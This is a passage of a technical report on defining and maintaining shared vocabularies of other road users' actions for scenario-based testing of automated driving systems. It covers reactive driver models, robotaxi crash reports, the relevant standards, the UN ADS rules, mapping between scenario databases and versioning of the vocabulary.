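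Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed a reactive alternative in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing*. Their simulated driver chooses manoeuvres with a behaviour tree, a set of rules that a program checks as the simulation runs. One kind of rule, a fallback, tries options in order until one works. For the oncoming car, the first option could be to brake hard if the ego vehicle is blocking the way, and the second to carry on with the planned deceleration. Another part of the model then works out a path and speed that a real car could follow.

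The reactive model reproduced all 18 types of vehicle-to-vehicle pre-crash situation in an NHTSA catalogue, except one variant of one type. Predefined trajectories worked effectively for only four types. In a comparison with recorded traffic at a busy urban junction, the model's simulated vehicles were 1.24 m from the real ones on average, and less than 0.55 m away in the best quarter of the scenarios.

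The comparison with trajectories provides little evidence of how well a list of actions with good triggers would have performed. The model itself relies on a list of actions, because its behaviour tree must select from named manoeuvres. Reactive drivers can therefore be combined with a fixed vocabulary, which defines the manoeuvres available to a driver while the model determines when to use them.

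Queiroz and colleagues also warn that even a realistic traffic model may never produce the dangerous encounter a tester wants, because traffic models are usually designed to keep simulated drivers from colliding. Their own model lets the tester set targets, such as the gap at which a car cuts in, and then plans the motion to meet them.

A crash on 3 June 2022 shows how quickly two vehicles' decisions can come to depend on each other. A Cruise robotaxi was making an unprotected left turn, like the ego vehicle in the running example. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would turn right into its path, so the robotaxi braked hard in the junction. The car then left the turning lane, drove straight on and hit the robotaxi's rear right side.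 Cruise had recorded only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns.

The report doesn't say why the driver changed course. If the driver was steering round the stopped robotaxi, a scripted test would include that movement only if someone had thought of it. A reactive model might produce it without a script, but only if its designers had allowed for drivers who speed in a turning lane and avoid obstacles.

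### How to search for omissions

The easiest way to look for gaps is to add an "other" label. SDL has one, "miscellaneous", but only for the ego vehicle's observed behaviour. Without such a label for other road users, labellers have to choose the nearest action, so unusual behaviour gets recorded as ordinary behaviour. "Other" should be separate from "unclear", which is for recordings too poor to judge. Someone then has to watch the "other" recordings regularly and group similar ones.

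An "other" label records unusual behaviour only if the labeller notices it. A program that checks speed and lane position might well label the towed pickup "drive". An estimate of unseen label sequences won't find such cases either, because it counts only sequences of existing labels. The tester can look for them by rebuilding every recorded motion from its labels and parameters and checking the ones that differ most from the recordings. In a collection the size of the one used for *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)*, the worst 1% would be about 260 trajectories, which one person could watch in a few hours.

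The measure of error has to suit the type of behaviour missing from the vocabulary. A car that swerves 1 m around a cyclist is only 1 m from where "drive" would put it, whereas braking early or late in the left turn produced an error of about 5 m along the road. A ranking by total distance would put the swerve far below the braking errors, so sideways errors need a separate list.

A check that compares only positions could still miss the towed pickup, because the rebuilt pickup's centre might be in exactly the right place even if its angle is wrong. If the real pickup is 5.5 m long, 2 m wide and at 20° to the lane, its corners reach 1.88 m to either side of its centre, compared with 1 m if it were in line with the lane. The check should compare the vehicles' outlines as well as their positions.

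Reconstruction can't show that the vocabulary lacks a signal such as a headlight flash, because flashing the headlights doesn't move the car. Crash and near-miss reports are more useful for finding these gaps. For each report, one engineer can use the vocabulary to describe what the other road user did, and a second can build a test from that description alone. If the test leaves out whatever made the situation difficult, the vocabulary is missing something.

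Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a crash that suits this exercise well. An articulated bus pulled out in front of a Cruise robotaxi, and its rear section hid the front section from view. When the bus slowed, the software predicted the rear section's motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward and pulling it along. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

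| Incident | Actions that fit the other road user | What the actions leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | Reverse, or drive | The angle and the connection to the tow truck |
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | Drive, decelerate | One section hides the other |
| Oncoming car in a turning lane (Cruise) | Change lane, drive | The driver ignores the lane's purpose |
| Car in a driveway (Zoox) | Drive, stop | It could still pull out |
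| School bus (Waymo) | Stopped | The lights and stop arm |

A simple list can at least roughly describe the movements of all five road users. These incidents are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a longer list of movements wouldn't fill the most important gaps. The details that mattered were mostly the vehicle's shape, its signals and what its driver might do next.

Crash reports only cover problems that have already happened, so testers also ask experts to look for hazards in advance. Experts can use Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method for finding ways a system's control decisions could become unsafe. WMG used an extended version to identify hazardous situations and turned them into logical scenarios with pass and fail criteria. In the left turn, the unsafe decision is to go when the oncoming car won't stop. Experts would ask what could make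 going look safe, and would soon think of an indicator left on by mistake or a headlight flash meant for someone else.

Another approach in the SDL document is to go through the rules in the Highway Code, the British guide for road users, and generate scenarios close to the point where someone breaks one. This should be good at finding signals and priority disputes, but it is less likely to find a pickup travelling backwards at an angle, so the recordings are still necessary.

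### Choosing between a label, a parameter and a reactive model

A missing behaviour doesn't always need a new label. Adding "U-turn" to SDL would create five more identifiers, one for each relative manoeuvre, raising the total from 33 to 38. The number of three-phase sequences for one road user would rise from 35,937 to 54,872. Adding "swerve left" and "swerve right" too would bring the totals to 48 identifiers and 110,592 sequences, about three times the current number of sequences. Old recordings would also need relabelling before anyone could compare the totals.

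The U-turn is probably worth adding to the vocabulary as a separate action. It puts a car across lanes it would otherwise stay out of, and the ego vehicle may have to respond quite differently than it would to a left turn. Testers also need to count U-turns, which is difficult if they are recorded only as unusual values of another action.

A parameter is better for differences of degree. A description of the towed pickup needs the angle between where it points and where it moves, which is zero for most vehicles, and a note that another vehicle is towing it. The same parameter would describe a car skidding on ice. Testers would have to group the angles into bands to count them, as they can with braking rates.

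A sequence of actions can also have its own name. Neis and Beyerer distinguish atomic manoeuvres from composed ones, and they see an advantage in a set of atomic behaviours from which people can build all the others. "Creep" could then be the name of a short sequence of "drive" and "stop", with the distance of each movement as a parameter. People could search for the term, and the vocabulary would not need a new action.

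A reactive model makes sense when a road user's behaviour depends on what the ego vehicle does, as when two drivers each wait for the other to go first, because no list of labels can specify that behaviour in advance. However, this makes results harder to compare, as happens when the program of Rong and colleagues adjusts other vehicles during a run. One solution is to use reactive drivers to find difficult encounters, then save the actions and triggers from each as a scripted test. Each new version of the driving system then starts from the same conditions, and the tester can return to the reactive model if a version behaves so differently that the script no longer makes sense.

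## Agreeing on a shared vocabulary and keeping it up to date

A test team that adds "U-turn" to its own list of actions has to relabel only its own recordings. If twenty organisations share the list, they all have to accept the new label, apply the same definition and update their data. This extra work is worthwhile only if a shared list has benefits that a private one can't provide.

One benefit of combining collections is having more examples of rare actions. Bao and colleagues found only ten nudges to the right in their whole collection. Ten collections of that size might contain about a hundred, and an average of a hundred cases is about three times as precise as an average of ten.

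But pooling works only if everyone means the same thing by "nudge". Of the 27 actions that Bao and colleagues' first rule labelled as nudges, 14 were lane borrowings. If five of the ten collections used that rule with the same error rate, and the other five had correct labels, about 54 of the 154 "nudges" in the pool would be lane borrowings. The average sideways movement would be too large, and adding more data of the same kind would not correct it.

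Shared definitions also make test results easier to compare. If one laboratory labels any braking above 0.4 m/s² "decelerate" and another starts at 1.37 m/s², the same ADS may have different failure rates in their "decelerate" tests because the second laboratory's cars brake harder. A regulator comparing evidence from several manufacturers has the same problem, and would also have to learn each company's terms before reading its tests.

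### What each standard fixes

Several standards deal with scenarios, but few list what other road users do. ISO 34501 defines terms, and *Hi-Drive Driving Scenario Concept* (Sonntag, Weber and colleagues, 2023) matches its own terms to them. Its "driving scenario" can be a functional, abstract or logical scenario in ISO's terms, and a single recorded instance is a concrete scenario.

ISO 34502, the source of the 24 motorway disturbances, describes a process for evaluating safety during development. It names only a few actions of other vehicles. According to ASN's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it also leaves out misuse and cybersecurity.

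The British standards body BSI describes operating conditions in one taxonomy, *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), and behaviour in another, BSI Flex 1891. BSI's *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* introduces Flex 1891, which arranges the behaviours of both the ADS and "other road actors" in a hierarchy. It divides these behaviours into signalling, positioning and manoeuvres, so an indicator or a headlight flash can be listed separately from movements.

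The American engineering body SAE International has a similarly titled but narrower document, *Ontology and Lexicon for Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicle Behaviors and Maneuvers* (2023), known as J3164. It covers only the vehicle that the ADS drives, and only in routine driving. In the running example, it would apply to the ego vehicle's left turn but not to the oncoming car's braking. It also assumes left-hand-drive vehicles and traffic that drives on the right, so users in Britain or Japan have to adapt it.

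| Document | What it fixes | Whose behaviour it names |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34501 | Terms for scenarios | Nobody's in particular |
| ISO 34502 | A safety evaluation process for limited-access highways | The ego vehicle and vehicles that disturb it |
| ISO 34504 | A way to categorise scenarios with tags | Any road user, through examples |
| ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL | A language that simulators can run | Any road user the writer includes |
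| BSI PAS 1883 | A taxonomy of operating conditions | Nobody's in particular |
| BSI Flex 1891 | A hierarchy of behaviours | The ADS and other road users |
| SAE J3164 | Terms for routine driving | The ADS-operated vehicle only |

A company can follow several of these standards at once and still need its own definition of "decelerate", including a threshold.

### Why a list of the ego vehicle's duties is not enough

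In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) list 21 behaviours an ADS should be capable of. They work at Torc Robotics, an American developer of automated trucks, and describe the list as illustrative. Eight of the behaviours are for motorways, eight for towns and five for hubs, the depots where trucks queue and dock.

All 21 entries are behaviours of the ego vehicle, and only "cut-in response" names something another driver does. "Unprotected left turn" is a single entry that specifies when the turn may begin (the gap in oncoming traffic is acceptable and no pedestrian is in the way), when it ends, and how to measure success. A tester could tick it off after trying just one case, whether the oncoming car brakes early, brakes late or holds its speed. Apart from the cut-in, a test set could cover the whole list without any other car changing its speed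 or lane.

Shinde and colleagues add variety by combining each behaviour with conditions from the six-layer model:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

Here b is a behaviour, ω is a choice of conditions from all six layers, and ⊗ means placing the behaviour in those conditions. Their worked example is a lane change on a three-lane road, at night and in rain, while another car cuts into the target lane with an initial time to collision of 1.5 s. The other car's cut-in comes from layer 4, which contains the moving objects. The formula can therefore produce a braking oncoming car only if braking is already on that layer's list of possibilities, which an action vocabulary provides.

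WMG raised a related problem in April 2026, when it proposed a correction to the draft guidance for new UN rules. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), published on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle regulations, WMG's reason was that an ODD doesn't define traffic behaviour. A manufacturer can fully describe the roads, speeds and weather its system is designed for without specifying how other drivers behave.

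The list of duties is still useful, because "decelerate" doesn't specify how the ego vehicle should respond. A tester could make a table with the duties as rows and the other road users' actions as columns. The 13 possible two-action sequences for the oncoming car would then fill 13 cells in the row for the unprotected left turn, and the empty cells would show which tests are missing.

### What the UN rules require

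On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of Global Technical Regulation 26, adopted as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, which falls under a 1998 international agreement, and UN Regulation 185, which falls under a 1958 one. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the two texts were developed in parallel to keep their technical requirements the same.

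Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to news reports in June, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules require manufacturers to manage the system's safety throughout its life, test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft didn't set a single performance threshold.

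In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). Manufacturers therefore have to justify the scenarios they choose, and the rules don't appear to give them a fixed catalogue to run.

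Two European Commission proposals for the accompanying guidance, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show how this could work. In one, the scenarios for confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims, depend on the ADS feature, its ODD and the safety case. The other concerns tests of what the system does when it can no longer continue normally. It encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and why they ran that many, and it removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size.

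Annex 5 of the rules has a table of behaviours for pedestrians, cyclists and animals, all at the same level of detail, according to a May 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The table is close to an action list, but it is unclear from the report whether manufacturers have to test every behaviour in it or use its terms. Even a compulsory table would work as an action vocabulary only if it came with definitions and rules for combining the entries.

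The older Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping is more specific about scenarios. Its contents list, published by MarkLines, shows about 20 pages of guidance on critical traffic disturbances. Such guidance is easier to write for one narrow function than for any ADS, which the new rules have to cover. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG describes the new rules as "technology neutral and use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

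Regional rules may add more detail. According to EUR-Lex, EU law requires manufacturers to show that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios". Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on generating scenarios and measuring their coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party that its national regulation would add more detailed provisions to the global text. If each region develops its own list of behaviours, manufacturers will have to translate between them.

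### Translating between two vocabularies

Hi-Drive, a European research project, tested automated driving across borders and stored the resulting scenarios in a database. Sonntag and colleagues defined 36 basic driving scenarios for the database, grouped by whether the ego vehicle drives in its lane, changes lane, crosses a junction or turns. To make the data usable outside the project, they also published a table mapping their labels to the "base scenarios" of BASt, the German federal highway research institute.

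| Hi-Drive scenarios | BASt label | Effect of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of driving in lane, such as following an object | A separate label for each, such as `follow` | Little changes |
| Cut-in with a rear-end conflict | `enter` → `approach` | One label becomes a sequence of two |
| Cut-in with a sideswipe conflict | `lat_close_distance` | The label no longer mentions a cut-in |
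| Six kinds of lane change | `Lane_change` | The reason and the place disappear |
| Standstill | No row | No translation |
| Twenty kinds of crossing and turning | No row | No translation |

The table has no translation for 21 of the 36 scenarios. One of those 21 is the running example, which Hi-Drive labels "turning left interacting with an oncoming vehicle/bicycle". Hi-Drive can add a tag showing that the oncoming car goes straight on, but neither the label nor the tag records that it brakes.

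To see what happens to the totals, imagine a Hi-Drive collection with 300 approaches to other objects, 80 rear-end cut-ins, 20 sideswipe cut-ins and 60 lane changes, 12 of them at on-ramps. After translation:

- A count of "approach" labels rises from 300 to 380, because each rear-end cut-in now ends with one.
- A search for vehicles entering the lane finds 80 cut-ins instead of 100.
- A search for on-ramps finds nothing, although the 12 merges are still there among the 60 lane changes.

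The number of cut-ins also depends on how detailed the labels that the program translates are. Hi-Drive's general category "cut-in" maps to `enter` → `approach`, so a program that starts from that category translates all 100 cut-ins into this sequence, including the 20 that should have become `lat_close_distance`. A program should therefore start from the most detailed labels available.

Translating back is harder. If the recordings include positions, map matching could find the 12 on-ramp merges again. But the driver's reason for changing lane on an open stretch of road may depend on the planned route, which the BASt label doesn't contain.

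Small errors in a list also matter more once programs use it. The Hi-Drive document has two labels for on-ramps, one in the definitions and another in the translation table, so a program that looks for an exact match won't connect them. Three kinds of right turn are listed under a left-turn category, so a search for everything under "turning left" would also return them. In Hi-Drive's naming scheme, each label should begin with the label of its parent category, so a short program could have caught the misplaced right turns.

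### Linking scenario databases

Ten databases with ten different lists need 10 × 9 = 90 one-way translations if each owner wants to read all the others. With a common list, they need only 20, one into the common list and one out of it for each database. The EU-funded SUNRISE project (2022–2025) worked on this kind of link so that users could search several databases through one system while the owners kept their own data.

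A common list can also remove information that both sides have. If two databases record on-ramp merges but the common list has only "lane change", neither owner can find the other's merges. Each record should therefore keep its original label next to the common one.

Governments have discussed a shared collection of scenarios at the UN, but their plans have become more modest. In January 2024, the UN's telecommunications agency submitted a document, "Scenario Catalogue for Automated Driving Systems", and France presented its industrial scenario library, ADScene, and a paper on coordinating such libraries, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs. At a Paris workshop in November 2025, participants moved from the idea of a scenario database to that of a tool for sharing information that helps people create scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*.

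GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information* describes a later proposal to share "building blocks" for driving situations and lessons from incident investigations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force for this exchange in September 2026. The proposed terms in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI* give the task force two years and rule out scenarios for use in regulations, a regulatory catalogue and a regulatory database.

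The building blocks could well include actions such as braking or cutting in. The task force might then agree on how to describe an action without deciding which tests to require. Separating the two seems sensible, because countries that disagree about the tests can still agree on what "cut-in" means.

### Reasons not to standardise too early

A list takes more work to change as more recordings, labelling programs and tests depend on it. International bodies also work slowly. The global regulation took about ten years to finalise, according to Sidley, and the new task force's proposed terms require decisions by consensus. A poor definition of "lane change" could stay in use for a long time because existing data depends on it.

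Even basic terms can remain disputed. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road user". The experts pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A list can also reflect the traffic its writers know best. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that a draft of the EU rules did not systematically include wheelchair users and e-scooter riders. The general principles for deriving scenarios covered them in theory, but ETSC wanted explicit provisions for testing. Local driving habits cause similar gaps. A list written in a country where drivers rarely flash their headlights to give way may have no label for that signal.

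Another objection is that developers will tune their systems to the tests they know. Suppose a published test always uses the oncoming car from the left-turn example, which brakes evenly and reaches the crossing point after 4.5 s. A developer could tune the ego vehicle to go first whenever it sees the oncoming car begin to brake, and to be clear of the crossing point after 4.2 s, which passes the test with 0.3 s to spare. If the oncoming driver instead brakes only in the last two seconds, the car arrives after 3.9 s and hits the ego vehicle, though the label is still "decelerate".

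Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has recently added robustness variations to its tests. These change details of a known test so that tuning a car to one exact version is less useful. A regulator could do the same for an ADS by publishing the actions and their allowed ranges but choosing the exact values only on the day of the test. If an ADS fails in 10% of the versions that a label allows, a fixed test outside that 10% would always miss the problem, while 29 randomly chosen versions would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

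Random values make results less comparable, because one manufacturer may get harder versions than another. The regulator can avoid this by testing every system in a given year with the same secret values and publishing them afterwards.

Secret values don't help with behaviour that has no label, since developers have little reason to prepare for actions they know nobody will test. Some tests should therefore come from outside the list, for example from recent incidents.

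These objections are better arguments for a small shared list that is easy to extend than for having no shared list. Without one, organisations still build their own lists, and each list becomes harder to change as more data uses it.

### Versions, extensions and old recordings

Every change to the list should produce a new version number, and every label in a database should record the version that the labeller used. Each action also needs a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on its name or its place in the list. Because the Japanese framework has renumbered its disturbances, "scenario 4" could mean either a slow car ahead or a cut-in if a test report gives only that number.

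Names can change for trivial reasons. In November 2026, less than five months after the forum adopted the global regulation, its drafting group proposed correcting several wrong paragraph references and making the spelling consistent, for example by changing "organisation" to "organization", according to GlobalAutoRegs. A program that compares labels letter by letter would treat "manoeuvre" and "maneuver" as different actions unless both had the same identifier.

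How much work a new version causes depends on the change:

| Change to the list | Example | What to do with old data |
|---|---|---|
| Add an action | "U-turn" | Review recordings that might contain it |
| Split an action | "Lane change" into "lane change", "merge" and "branch" | Keep the old label as a general category, and add detail where a map allows it |
| Join two actions | "Halt" becomes part of "decelerate" | Convert the labels automatically |
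| Move a threshold | "Decelerate" from 0.4 to 1.24 m/s² | Recalculate from stored braking rates |

Suppose a database contains 100,000 turns recorded before "U-turn" was on the list. Until someone checks them for U-turns, the absence of U-turn labels doesn't mean that nobody made one. At 10 s per turn, a person would need about 278 hours to watch them all. If a program first selects the 2,000 turns in which the car's heading changed by more than 150°, the review takes less than six hours.

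A changed threshold is easier to overlook because the action keeps the same name. In the earlier example with mostly gentle braking, if a database raised its threshold from 0.4 to 1.24 m/s² between two years, braking would appear to have fallen by 77%. Giving the new definition a new identifier would be safer.

Coverage figures also need to include the vocabulary version. If the next version of SDL added U-turns, a test set that had covered 100% of the vehicle identifiers would cover only 87%. A regulator who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the developer had removed some tests.

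Organisations also need a way to add actions without waiting for a committee. A simple rule would require every private action to have a definition and a parent in the shared list. A company could add "creep" under "drive", and other users' programs would read it as "drive" until they were updated to recognise the new label. If several organisations add similar actions, the maintainers can agree on one definition and add it to the shared list.

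The maintainers also need to hear about problems from the people who use the list. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop discusses questions about applying the UN rules in practice and can propose amendments, which a separate working group then considers. For an action vocabulary, labellers could send recordings labelled "other" to a similar workshop, and a working group could decide whether those recordings need a new label, a parameter or neither.

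Relabelling is possible only if the necessary data still exists. If a database stores each action's parameters, the actions can be relabelled when a threshold changes. But a new distinction, such as that between nudging and lane borrowing, may require the original trajectory, the map or the video, and some owners delete video to save space or protect privacy. If the necessary data is gone, the old labels should stay under the old version of the vocabulary, and testers should report their totals separately.
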